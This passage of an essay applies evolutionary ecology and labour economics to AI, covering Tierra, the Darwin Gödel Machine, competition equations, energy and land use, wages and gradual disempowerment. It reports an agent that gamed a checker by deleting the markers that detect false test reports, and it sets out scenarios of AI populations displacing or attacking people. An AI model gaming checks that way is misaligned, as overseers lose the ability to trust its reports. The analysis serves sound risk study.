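Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent, so that an inspector could trace what each version inherited. Developers would have to show that they could shut a system down, and could not release one that obtained computing power or deployed itself without supervision. Rana and Singh call these limits thresholds, although most are prohibitions that don't specify a numerical value.

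We can try the checklist on two existing systems that the April paper discusses. The first is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray created around 1990. He wrote an 80-instruction program that copied itself, put it in the memory of a simulated computer and introduced occasional random errors. When the memory filled up, another routine deleted programs, mostly the oldest ones, so no person chose which programs survived.

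Before long, a parasitic program with only 45 instructions appeared. It had lost the code for copying itself and used a neighbour's instead. Because it was shorter, it took less time to copy, so it spread wherever there were enough neighbours to exploit. Some of the longer programs became resistant to it. Later, others evolved the ability to take over a parasite's processing time and use it to copy themselves. Boudry describes these developments as strikingly similar to those in living nature.

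Tierra is good evidence that open selection can produce selfish behaviour in very simple programs, without human malice or any text to imitate. But Ray had designed its programming language so that many random changes would leave a working program. Hintze's experiments showed that ordinary code is much more fragile. Tierra's programs also exploited only one another, since they could not run outside the simulated computer.

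The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, evolves a population of programming agents. The system picks an agent from its archive, usually one with good scores, and a language model rewrites part of the agent's code. The system then tests the new agent on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises. If the agent still works, it joins the archive and may have offspring of its own. After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot. The language model did not change, so all of the improvement came from the code around it.

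Müller and colleagues think such systems are gradually moving closer to open selection. Boudry disagrees because people chose the tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. He is right that this is breeding, by the definitions both sides use.

Even so, the breeders did not always get what they wanted. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to breed agents that would stop falsely reporting that they had run software tests. One agent achieved a perfect score without solving the problem, by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect false reports. This required neither a long history of blind selection nor a drive for self-preservation. The researchers noticed the trick and kept full control of the system, but the episode still supports Müller and colleagues' warning that breeding can go wrong when people select by outward results.

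Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine look much the same on Rana and Singh's checklist. Both create new copies or versions with inherited variations, some of which do better than others, and neither has free access to the outside world. Survival and test scores both count as selection pressures on the checklist, so it does not separate open selection from breeding. It would need another item on whether people can change the criterion or stop the reproduction. People could do so in both systems, since Ray could switch off his simulated computer and Zhang's team could end the experiment.

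### Growth without evolution

Whether AI systems are bred or naturally selected affects their traits, particularly whether they will resist attempts to stop them. It does not determine whether they will displace people, because one population can displace another without evolving.

Japanese knotweed came to Britain as a garden plant in the nineteenth century. It spreads there from broken pieces of stem and root, and nearly all British knotweed is a copy of a single plant. Selection has had almost no inherited variation to act on, yet knotweed has crowded out other plants along many riverbanks. It could do so because it already grew fast and Britain had suitable soil and few of its natural enemies.

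AI could grow in the same way if companies ran exact copies of one model on more and more chips. Even if the model did everything its owner asked, its data centres would take up land and use electricity, and the owner could outbid a nearby town for both.

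## Competition for energy, land and materials

Data centres use land and electricity that could serve other purposes, but this doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people the Earth can support. The effect depends on how much the needs of AI systems and people overlap, and on how large the AI population can become. Ecologists have studied this kind of competition in microbes, beetles and plants for about a century.

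### Niches and carrying capacity

A population's niche is the set of resources and conditions it depends on, and its carrying capacity is the largest size an environment can sustain. The Soviet biologist Gause, in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), measured a carrying capacity by putting five *Paramecium caudatum*, a single-celled animal, into half a cubic centimetre of nutrient medium and counting them every day. The curve he fitted rises from 20 animals after one day to 137 after two and 319 after three, then levels off at about 375. After one day they were multiplying at 95 per cent of the rate possible with unlimited room, and after four days at less than 2 per cent.

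When two species share a container, each leaves less room for the other. Hardin (1960) wrote in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, "Complete competitors cannot coexist." He meant that if two populations that don't interbreed occupy exactly the same niche in the same territory, and one multiplies even slightly faster, it will eventually displace the other completely.

Hintze mentions this principle as a reason to worry about AI, but does not claim to know whether AI and humans share a niche. We can't settle that question with the principle alone because, as Hardin pointed out, when biologists find two similar species living side by side, they assume that the niches differ in some way they have overlooked. No single case of coexistence could therefore refute the principle. The niches of people and AI clearly differ, since people need food and computers run on electricity. They are at most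 partial competitors, so we need a measure of how much their niches overlap.

### Two equations

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra worked out such a measure in the 1920s and 1930s. Let H be the number of people and A the number of AI instances:

Growth of H = r × H × (1 − (H + aA) / K)

Growth of A = s × A × (1 − (A + bH) / L)

K is the carrying capacity for people and L the carrying capacity for AI, each in the absence of the other. The growth rates of the two populations when they have plenty of room are r for people and s for AI. One AI instance takes up a human places, and one person takes up b AI places. AI has no effect on human numbers if a is zero, and if a is 1, each additional AI instance takes up as much room as an additional person.

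These overlaps depend on the environment as well as the two populations. In one of Gause's experiments, each *Stylonychia*, another single-celled animal, took up the places of 5.5 *Paramecium*, while each *Paramecium* took up only 0.12 of a *Stylonychia*'s place. But in a thicker medium with wild bacteria, *Paramecium* strongly held back *Stylonychia* and was hardly affected in return. The overlap between people and AI could likewise change with technology.

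To find out whether people can persist, imagine that AI has reached its capacity L and only a few people are left. AI then takes up aL of the K human places. If aL is less than K, the few people have room to increase. The same reasoning applies to a few AI instances in a world full of people, so the conditions are:

- People can recover from low numbers if aL < K.
- AI can recover from low numbers if bK < L.

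Two populations coexist if each tends to increase when it is rare and the other is established. If only one does, it excludes the other. If neither does, the outcome depends on the starting numbers. *The Competitive Exclusion Principle in Stochastic Environments* (Hening and Nguyen, 2018) applies the same test for coexistence to environments that vary at random.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the environment could support 10 billion people without AI or 100 billion AI instances without people. Each AI instance takes up 0.05 human places, and each person takes up one AI place. At capacity, AI would occupy 5 billion of the 10 billion human places, so people can persist. Setting both growth rates to zero gives H + 0.05A = 10 and A + H = 100, where H and A are the numbers of people and AI instances in billions. The solution is about 5.3 billion people and 94.7 billion AI instances, so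 the human population is about half what it would be without AI.

If each AI instance instead takes up 0.12 of a human place, AI at its capacity of 100 billion instances would occupy 12 billion places, which is more than exist. People would die out, and AI would grow to its capacity.

A larger AI capacity has the same effect as a larger overlap. At the original 0.05, people die out if AI capacity reaches 200 billion. Even an overlap of 0.001, which means that a thousand AI instances take up the room of one person, is fatal if AI can become numerous enough:

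| AI capacity (billions) | AI instances (billions) | People (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 991 | 9.0 |
| 5,000 | 4,995 | 5.0 |
| 9,000 | 8,999 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

Evidence that each AI instance uses very little of what people need therefore doesn't show that people are safe unless there is also reason to think that the number of instances will stay below K/a, or that the overlap will shrink as the AI population grows.

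### What fast reproduction changes

Neither condition depends on the growth rates r and s. With an overlap of 0.05, an AI population that can double every month and one that can double every ten years both end up at 94.7 billion. Hendrycks points out that AI could copy itself far faster than people have children, but this speed would mainly affect how soon the outcome arrives.

The human growth rate, r, also affects only the pace. If r is 2 per cent a year, the overlap is 0.12 and AI is already at capacity, a population of ten billion people would at first decline by 2.4 per cent a year, slowing to 0.4 per cent as people became rare. Doubling r would double both rates of decline, because r measures how quickly a population responds to good or bad conditions. This is partly an artefact of combining births and deaths in one number, but a higher r cannot prevent the decline of a population that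 has no room.

Speed of growth can matter when neither population could recover from low numbers, because a quick start may then decide the contest. It also decides the result in an example of Hardin's, in which a bank pays one depositor 2 per cent interest and another 2.01 per cent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, in proportion to what each holds. The depositor with the higher rate eventually owns everything, although equal deposits would take about 141,000 years to reach a ratio of a million to one. In this example, the bank always removes the same share from both accounts, and interest rates never fall as the balances grow.

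In his best-known experiment, Gause grew *Paramecium caudatum* and a smaller relative, *Paramecium aurelia*, together on a fixed daily ration of bacteria, and removed a tenth of the animals every day to count them. On the same ration, *P. aurelia* alone reached a total volume of 105 units and *P. caudatum* alone reached 64. But each unit of *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*, and 64 × 1.64 is 105, so the two conditions for persistence were almost exactly balanced. *P. aurelia* could grow at 1.12 per day, against 0.79 for *P. caudatum*, so it replaced its losses faster and took over some of the other's food after each removal, until *P. caudatum* disappeared.

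Fast reproduction helps when repeated disasters or other causes keep killing members of both populations. An AI population could recover quickly from mass deletion if its chips survived, while people would need decades to recover from a comparable loss. The faster-growing population can still lose, however. In later work with two colleagues, Gause found conditions in which *P. caudatum* grew faster but *P. aurelia* tolerated waste products better, so *P. aurelia* would win where waste was the main obstacle to growth.

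### Getting by on the least

According to a rule developed by the American ecologist David Tilman, when two populations need the same scarce resource, the winner is the one that can survive when less of it is left (Simha, 2022). Ecologists write the lowest resource level that will sustain a population as R* ("R-star").

A growing population uses up its resource until births just balance deaths. If one species can hold steady when a pond contains 2 units of phosphate and another needs 5, the first keeps growing until only 2 units are left, and the second starves. Wang and Liu (2019), in *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems*, simulate two consumers that are equally good at feeding but have death rates of 0.0006 and 0.0005. The first needs a resource level of 0.0006 to hold steady, while the second needs only 0.0005, so the second keeps growing until too little is left for the first,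 which dies out. A species can therefore win a competition for food by living longer, without getting better at feeding.

R* measures how scarce a resource can become before a population shrinks, not how much each member uses. A person runs on about 100 watts, and an H100-equivalent on roughly 1,300 including cooling. People would not necessarily outlast AI in an energy shortage, though, because most people die within about two months without food, while a company can switch off half its chips for a year and then restart them. A dormant AI population would lose little beyond the slow ageing of its equipment, provided that someone maintained it.

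In a market, a scarce resource usually has a high price, so the equivalent of a low R* would be the ability to pay a high price for energy and still cover other costs.

### Using up a resource and attacking a rival

Two flocks of sheep compete by eating the same grass. Lions kill hyena cubs, which reduces the number of hyenas even when there is plenty of prey. Ecologists call this kind of direct harm interference. Some cases lie in between. Gause found that two species of yeast in well-aired tubes limited each other almost entirely through the alcohol they produced, and stopped growing before they had used up their food.

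In *Civil Wars*, Affili, Dipierro and colleagues (2020) add deliberate attacks to the competition equations. Let U be the aggressor's numbers and V the defender's, each as a fraction of what the territory could feed:

Growth of U = U × (1 − U − V) − pcU

Growth of V = qV × (1 − U − V) − pU

Here p is the level of aggression, c is the aggressor's losses for each loss it inflicts, and q is the defender's natural growth rate relative to the aggressor's. Members of both populations use the same amount of resources. The number of casualties depends only on the size of the aggressor population, because the aggressor seeks out its victims instead of meeting them by chance.

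If both sides grow equally fast, so that q is 1, subtracting c times the second equation from the first shows that U − cV never changes sign. The aggressor therefore wins if it starts with more than c times the defender's numbers and loses if it starts with fewer, however aggressive it is. An aggressor that loses as many members as it kills has to start as the larger side, but one that loses a single member for every hundred it kills can win from slightly more than a hundredth of the defender's size.

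When the growth rates differ, the timing of aggression matters. Affili and colleagues prove that if an aggressor can win, it can do so by changing its level of aggression at most once. They also find that if pc is greater than 1, the aggressor loses members faster than it could replace them even in an empty territory, so it shrinks for as long as the war lasts.

An AI population could thus displace people without harming anyone directly, by using the resources they need, but it would have to be very large. A hostile population could be much smaller and still do this if it could inflict heavy losses while suffering few itself. People can also interfere, for instance by deleting copies or cutting the power to a data centre. Nobody has measured c for such a conflict, and the model leaves out alliances, surrender and the possibility that each side needs the other.

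### When competitors coexist

Competitive exclusion seems to be rare in nature. According to Wang and Liu, one gram of soil from a tropical rainforest can contain between 2,000 and 18,000 distinct microbial genomes. Many species of plankton live together in water with few kinds of nutrients, which the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson called the paradox of the plankton.

The simplest way for competitors to coexist is to depend on several resources. In the standard theory, the number of species that can live together at steady numbers cannot exceed the number of resources that limit them. Two species can share two nutrients if each is better than the other at surviving a shortage of a different one. But in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, Armstrong and McGehee (1976) constructed a model in which any number of species coexist on four resources. Earlier proofs that this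 was impossible had assumed that each species' growth rate increases linearly with the supply of resources.

Hening and Nguyen list other ways competing species can avoid exclusion. Two predators can live on one prey species if one eats the larvae and the other the adults, and two herbivores can live on one plant if they eat different parts. Differences between places can also allow both species to persist. Wang and Liu add a mechanism in which several predators chase the same prey at once and interfere with one another.

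Changing conditions can have the same effect, since a species may survive bad years by doing well in good ones. Hutchinson thought that plankton coexisted because conditions never stayed the same long enough for one species to win. Hening and Nguyen found that whether species coexist depends on how conditions change. If growth rates depend linearly on resources and fluctuate around an average, one species still dies out, but the fluctuations can affect which one.

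For example, suppose two species use a resource in the same way. When rare, the first grows by an average of 10 per cent a year and the second by 8 per cent, so the first would win under constant conditions. Now suppose their growth rates fluctuate, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points for the first species and 10 for the second. Fluctuations reduce long-run growth by half the variance, to 5.5 per cent for the first species and 7.5 per cent for the second, so the second wins. An AI lineage might be exposed to such large fluctuations if all its instances had the same flaw or relied on the same few factories.

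Two competing species can both survive when their environment switches at random. Hening and Nguyen give an example in which the same species would win in either environment alone, yet both persist when the environment keeps switching. All of these results concern survival, and a surviving population can still be much smaller than it was before its competitor arrived.

### What people and data centres use

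Gause quotes the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who observed that the materials of life are abundant in air, water and soil. Boltzmann argued that living things compete instead for the usable energy that flows from the hot sun to the cold earth. Plants capture some of it with their leaves, and animals compete for what the plants have made.

Human bodies use 825 gigawatts, or about 7,200 terawatt-hours of food energy a year. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, roughly a fifteenth as much, according to the International Energy Agency. The agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that they will use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, about a seventh of the energy in people's food. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the projected increase. These figures cover all data centres, including those that store photographs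 and stream films, so AI's own share is smaller.

This comparison gives a sense of scale but does not measure competition, because food and electricity are not interchangeable. Data centres compete more directly with other users of electricity, such as homes, factories and hospitals. They use less than 2 per cent of the world's electricity, and are projected to use about 3 per cent in 2030. The share can be much higher where they cluster. In Ireland they used 21 per cent of metered electricity in 2023, more than all the country's urban homes combined.

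Solar farms and crops can compete for land. A solar farm produces about 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, while a good wheat field yields about 0.3 watts of food energy. Solar farms supplying all 1,000 terawatt-hours to data centres would cover about 11,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Jamaica. The world has about 48 million square kilometres of farmland, including pasture, so data centres are far from displacing agriculture.

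We can estimate the worst-case overlap from the same figures. An H100-equivalent would need about 130 square metres of solar panels, and there are about 1,900 square metres of cropland per person. If all the panels stood on cropland, each H100-equivalent would take up about 0.07 human places, which is between the harmless and fatal values in the earlier example. The real figure is far lower, because developers can build in deserts or use other power sources, and because newer chips need less electricity for the same computing. But it could rise if the better sites ran out.

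Data centres consume far less water than farms. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency put their consumption at about 560 billion litres a year, including water used to generate their electricity, and expected about 1,200 billion by 2030. Farms withdraw about 5,000 times the lower figure, though some of that water returns to rivers and the ground. Water shortages are local, so a single large data centre can make one much worse in a dry valley. Its owner can often save water by using more electricity for cooling, but a farmer can't replace the water that crops need with electricity.

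Competition is much stronger for memory chips, which AI servers, phones and personal computers all need. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity. In a forecast reported in December 2026, it expected the average smartphone price to rise by about 29 per cent that year, and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14 per cent. AI processors also compete with other products for space in the most advanced chip factories. This is displacement in the sense that a resource moves from one use to another. It makes life harder for people who need a cheap phone for work or banking, but it doesn't threaten anyone's food supply.

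AI and human demand currently overlap most for manufactured goods and least for the things that keep people alive. Shortages of manufactured goods also limit AI's growth. The International Energy Agency names delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as the main constraints, and people are working to remove all of them.

The competition equations also treat overlap as fixed, but real populations may help each other at first and compete later. For the first few days of Gause's experiment, *P. caudatum* grew better with *P. aurelia* than alone, probably because the extra paramecia kept the bacteria at a more suitable density. *P. aurelia* began to harm it as the food ran out. AI that improves crops or medicine could raise the number of people the world can support, yet still compete with them once land or energy became scarce.

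### Would AI want the same places?

In *Pan-Evo*, Sherwin (2024) argues that conflict may be limited because people and machines do best in very different environments. People need water and oxygen, and their crops need carbon dioxide, but all three can damage computers. Manufacturers can also build machines that withstand much more radiation and a much wider range of temperatures than people can. Places that suit machines are therefore scarce on Earth but common elsewhere, such as on the Moon and Mars. Sherwin thinks that if AI is actually intelligent, it will mostly settle in such places and avoid a harmful competition with humans.

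The amount of energy in space supports this argument. The sun gives off about two billion times as much light as reaches the Earth, so an AI population that could build freely in space would give up almost no energy by leaving the Earth alone. Deserts on Earth also have room for energy production. Solar farms covering the Sahara could produce about 90 terawatts, more than four times all the energy people use today.

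Today's AI depends on things that are easiest to find near people. Its factories, power lines and repair crews are on Earth, and so are air and water, which carry heat away easily. In a vacuum, heat can leave only as radiation, so a one-gigawatt data centre in space would need more than a square kilometre of radiator panels to stay at room temperature. Machines may tolerate the Moon much better than people do and still be cheaper to run on Earth, so AI could grow very large here before it had much reason to leave.

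A population does not leave a habitat just because a better one exists elsewhere. Plants grow in both rich and poor soil wherever they can maintain themselves. If one AI lineage used only the Moon while another used both the Moon and the Earth, the second would have more resources and could outgrow the first. Sherwin's argument works better for a single AI that weighs what it could lose in a conflict and can restrain all its copies than for many lineages under open selection.

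A large enough AI economy would also run out of land that nobody else wants. The International Energy Agency projects that data centres will use an average of 0.11 terawatts in 2030, and their consumption is doubling roughly every five years. If that continued, about 48 years later they would need all the power that a Sahara covered in solar panels could supply. About 13 more years of growth would require an additional area as large as all the world's farmland. This calculation assumes that demand keeps growing and that nobody moves the industry into space or stops it, and any of these assumptions could be wrong. It shows how quickly a growing population can go from using spare land to needing land that feeds people.

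Nuclear or fusion power would need much less land, but it would add heat to the planet. If AI released 2,000 terawatts of heat, about a hundred times humanity's present energy use, it would add nearly 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which has about the same warming effect as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. This waste heat would make the environment worse for humans even if they lived far from the AI systems, much as the alcohol from one yeast population made the environment worse for the other in Gause's tubes.

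## Competition through wages, prices and ownership

Where the law protects property, a company that wants a farmer's field for a data centre has to buy or rent it. People can keep their food, homes and land as long as they can pay for them. The money can come from work, from assets they own, or from relatives or the state. AI could take resources from people without breaking any law if it lowered these incomes or raised the price of what people need. Most working-age adults live mainly on wages, the income AI threatens most directly.

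### The wage ceiling

Suppose an AI instance can do the same work as a clerk and costs $0.50 an hour to run. A firm that pays its clerk $5 an hour could save $4.50 an hour by switching, and a rival that has already switched can charge its customers less. The clerk's wage therefore can't stay above $0.50 an hour for long. If the clerk needs $4,000 a year to survive, working 2,000 hours at that wage would bring in only $1,000. Earning the full $4,000 would take 8,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year.

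The ceiling depends on how well the AI works. If the AI is twice as fast as the clerk, the ceiling falls to $0.25. If someone has to check its work at a cost of $0.30 an hour, the ceiling rises to $0.80. The ceiling disappears if customers insist on a human priest or childminder, because the AI then isn't offering the same service. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that many customers would insist for long. He suggests that few parents would refuse a far better artificial doctor for their sick child just because it lacked the human touch.

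A low running cost gives AI an advantage in the labour market like the one Tilman's rule describes in ecology, because its owner can keep it working for pay too low for a person to survive on.

But the running cost includes what the chips could earn elsewhere. If electricity and wear come to $0.50 an hour, and a drug company would pay $10 for the same hour, nobody can rent that hour for clerical work for less than $10. A clerk who does the same work in an hour can then earn up to $10. In Restrepo's model, the most a person can earn for an hour's work is the amount of computing needed to reproduce it, multiplied by the value of each unit of computing in its other uses. Wages never reach zero, because a person who works frees some computing for something else. Whether people could live on those wages depends on how scarce computing is.

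### Comparative advantage

Suppose an AI instance with a robot body can write ten reports or cook four meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. The AI is better at both, but it gives up two and a half reports for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a report. If the person cooks one more meal and the AI cooks one fewer, there are as many meals as before and two more reports. If each meal trades for one report, the person gets two reports for an hour of cooking, twice as many as they could write in that time, and the AI's owner also gains.

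This is comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo explained in 1817 with trade between England and Portugal. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) applies it to a world in which AI is better than people at everything. In his example, a certain amount of computing can produce $1,000 of value in a medical appointment or $2,000 in electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 in the same appointment. It still makes sense for the human to see the patient, because using the computing for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering. Smith's argument requires a limit on AI that doesn't apply to people, and he thinks scarce computing power is one.

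The argument shows that people gain from trade, but not that they gain enough to live on. If an hour of the AI's time costs $0.50, it can supply a meal for 12.5 cents. A person who cooks two meals an hour can earn no more than 25 cents an hour, despite having a comparative advantage in cooking. People could earn the $2 an hour they need only if an hour of the AI's time cost at least $4. Matthew Barnett's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by Epoch AI, points out that people can have a comparative advantage and still earn too little to buy food. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one.

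Smith replies that AI will never become cheap in the relevant sense, because the more AI there is, the richer society becomes and the more people will pay for its best uses. This is plausible for the next few years. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced over two years could run enough agents to work more hours than all US knowledge workers. The 171 million agents at the top of Epoch AI's range for frontier models, running 168 hours a week, would work as many hours as about 720 million people with 40-hour weeks, which is only about a fifth of the world's workforce.

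In the longer run, companies can increase the supply of computing by manufacturing more chips, whereas England had no way to create more trading partners like Portugal. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that Smith's model, like most models, relies on simplifying assumptions that fail in situations very different from the one it was made for. Once the most valuable uses have all the computing they need, additional chips go to less valuable ones, so the price of computing can fall even as society gets richer. The same work also requires less computing as programs improve. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen 13-fold a year.

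Restrepo has a better argument for optimism. If AI made workers as a group worse off, some of them could move to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. Total wages therefore can't fall below their old level, even though labour's share of income shrinks towards zero as computing grows. Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if land and energy are scarce, because people in the zone would have to compete for them with the AI economy.

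### When land is scarce

Barnett's essay for Epoch AI uses a standard equation to show what scarcity does to wages. With illustrative exponents, it is:

Output = technology × labour^0.6 × capital^0.3 × land^0.1

Labour includes AI instances that can replace workers, and capital means things like factories and roads. Each worker's wage is proportional to output divided by labour. If AI makes labour a thousand times more plentiful, a wage that starts at $30 an hour changes as follows:

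| What grows | Output | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Labour a thousandfold | 63 times as high | $1.89 |
| Labour and capital a thousandfold | 501 times as high | $15 |
| The same, while technology doubles | 1,002 times as high | $30 |

Wages collapse if companies add AI instances much faster than anyone can build factories, railways and power lines. If this capital grows as fast as the number of AI instances, wages only halve, and doubling the level of technology offsets the loss.

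Even then, an hour's wage rents only a thousandth of the land it used to, because rents rise with total output, while wages rise with output per worker. Cropland in the United States typically rents for around $400 a hectare a year. At that rate, one person's share of the world's cropland (1,900 square metres) costs about $76 a year, or two and a half hours' pay at $30 an hour. If an hour's wage rented a thousandth as much, the same land would cost about 2,500 hours' pay a year, more than a full-time job provides. This assumes that AI workers need land as much as today's economy does, and that farmers don't learn to grow more on each hectare.

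Barnett guessed in January 2025 that wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. He expects innovation to keep wages up for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to think that innovation must eventually slow down, but we can infer very little from it about this century.

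Smith accepts that his argument could fail if energy is scarce, since people and AI both need it. In the 2026 reissue of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he writes that the real economic danger is AI taking so much land and energy that too little remains for people, and he favours legal limits on data centres. He also thinks this may never happen, because turning energy into computing is so expensive. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, so factories may limit the supply of AI long before energy does.

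### What happened to working horses

In 1915, American farms had about 26 million horses and mules. By 1960 they had about 3 million, a decline of just under 5 per cent a year. Horses could still do some work, but as the economic historian Gregory Clark has pointed out, what they could earn no longer covered the cost of their feed. According to Smith, feed had become cheaper. Horses were expensive because they needed stables on urban land and people to look after them, and that land and labour had become more valuable in other uses.

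Working horses are a real case in which comparative advantage did not protect a population of workers. Around 1915, about a quarter of America's cropland grew feed for working animals. As tractors replaced the animals, farmers switched most of that land to other crops. The country now has six to seven million horses, which people keep mostly for riding, racing and shows.

Horses owned no property, though, and whatever they earned went to their owners, who also decided how many foals were born and sent unwanted animals to slaughter. People decide for themselves whether to have children. Many own land, houses or shares, and many can vote for a government that will tax those who own more. Retired people already live without wages, and rich countries spend about 8 per cent of their income on public pensions.

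In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much better off even as wages collapse, because they will have other income. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but a much larger economy could provide that income. Paying $4,000 a year to everyone alive would cost about $33 trillion, more than a quarter of what the world now produces. If AI made the world economy ten times larger, the same payments would cost less than 3 per cent of world output.

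Distribution is the harder problem. The poorer half of the world's adults own only about 2 per cent of its wealth, so most of them could not live on rent or dividends. Voters can tax only companies within their own country's reach, and most leading AI companies are in the United States or China, where a farmer in Chad has no vote. Smith thinks that governments would stop AI owners from pricing people out of food and energy. But one of his own examples is a famine that killed millions of Indians in the late nineteenth century. Growing cash crops for distant buyers probably made it worse, and Indians had no vote on how Britain governed them.

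### AI systems as consumers

*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) describes humans and machines in the same terms, whereas economists usually treat machines as objects that firms buy. Both supply labour, both use up goods to maintain themselves and multiply, and the size of each population depends on how many goods it receives. Output depends on both kinds of labour and on a resource in fixed supply, such as land, and whatever machines use up is unavailable to people.

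Machines may still leave people with more than they had before. Suppose each machine uses up three units of goods a year. If adding a machine raises output by five units, it leaves two more for people, but if it raises output by only two, it leaves one fewer. Because land is limited, each additional machine tends to add less than the one before. AI could therefore support a growing human population at first and then begin to displace it, without any change in how the machines behave.

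How the two populations divide the output depends on ownership, or on force where the law fails. Korinek notes that machines might accumulate property through greater productivity or patience. Suppose people and a group of self-owning AI companies start with equal wealth, and both earn 5 per cent a year on it. The people spend three fifths of their return, so their wealth grows by 2 per cent a year, while the companies reinvest everything. After a century, people are seven times as rich but own only 5 per cent of the total. Whether they are better off depends on how much the prices of the things they need have risen.

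Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* summarises what Korinek and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz expect from such competition. Either autonomous machines form their own economy, or rich people enhance themselves so much that they become, in effect, a separate species. In both cases, superintelligent beings take a growing share of scarce resources and push most ordinary people below subsistence. People would gain from trade at first, because machines mostly need materials such as silicon, but they would start to lose out when land and energy became scarce.

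Korinek's remedies include a guaranteed subsistence income and a "human reservation", meaning resources that people own under restricted property rights. These restrictions would probably have to ban selling. Otherwise, a family could sell its farm to an AI company for a fortune, live well for years, and then find that food prices had risen faster than its savings.

The theory's main weakness is that it treats AI systems as consumers in their own right, although they own nothing today. Korinek regards firms such as Google and Facebook as the most tangible artificial agents so far, and counts the $20 billion that tech companies spent on server farms in 2018 as resources absorbed by machines. But that money went to builders, chipmakers and their investors, who could spend it on houses and food. The theory explains what could happen if AI systems gained property, or if their owners let them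 reinvest everything indefinitely, but the spending on server farms is not evidence that either has begun.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence even if AI systems owned nothing. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, labour receives around 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Firms produce coffee because people with wages want to drink it. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives even autocrats a reason to keep their populations reasonably healthy and educated.

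If AI replaced workers, more money would go to the owners of AI and less to wage earners, so firms would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would need its citizens less. They could still vote, but they would have lost the power to withhold their labour, and AI companies could use their growing wealth to influence elections and public opinion. This would happen even if no AI system sought power, as long as firms and governments that didn't rely on people kept out-competing those that did.

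Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, or because businesses stop maintaining the supply chains people rely on. People lose control over resources in both cases, but only absolute disempowerment is likely to reduce human numbers.

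Oil states are a partial test, because their governments can raise a lot of money without much help from most citizens. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, with a large public fund that invests the proceeds. In the Gulf monarchies, citizens receive generous benefits but have few political rights, and the foreign workers who do most of the labour receive much less. A government can evidently provide for people whose work it doesn't need, especially if it had strong institutions before the money came. But these states all still depend on human soldiers, police and engineers, so they don't show what would happen if a government needed nobody.

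*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a serious gap, because building better AI requires courts that enforce contracts, universities that train engineers and governments that maintain the electricity supply. If these institutions decayed along with human influence, progress might stop before people lost control completely. People depend on the same institutions, so this would not necessarily be a good outcome.

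### Wages and jobs so far

The wage ceiling already seems close for some office work. *Agent经济学拐点*, a Chinese news report by 赵, cites estimates by an investor at the venture capital firm a16z that an AI agent that operates a computer costs about $6 to $8 an hour, compared with about $10 for an outsourced worker in India and $30 to $45 for an office worker in the United States. On a standard test of such work, the best model completed 85 per cent of tasks, and human testers about 72 per cent.

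An investor in AI has reason to make such comparisons look favourable. Even with an 85 per cent success rate, an agent will complete a process of ten such tasks only about one time in five, if failures are independent. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on their organisation's work, including graphic design and research planning, and the leading models scored 65 per cent on average. AI doesn't yet set a firm ceiling on wages for work like this.

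AI can also be more expensive than the people who use it. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) quotes an Nvidia vice president who says computing costs his team far more than its employees do. Nvidia still employs them, presumably because they make the computing more productive. The cost of AI could fall quickly. If a $7 agent-hour fell 13-fold in price in a year, it would cost about 54 cents. But Roodman and Bye measured the cost of reaching fixed test scores, and many companies spend their savings on better models or more of them.

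The evidence on pay and employment is mixed. In a 2025 study of US payroll data, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 per cent relative to less exposed work, while pay had hardly changed. Also in 2025, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. Both studies predate the best current agents. A company founder quoted in 赵's report said that models weren't good enough to run such work unsupervised until February 2026.

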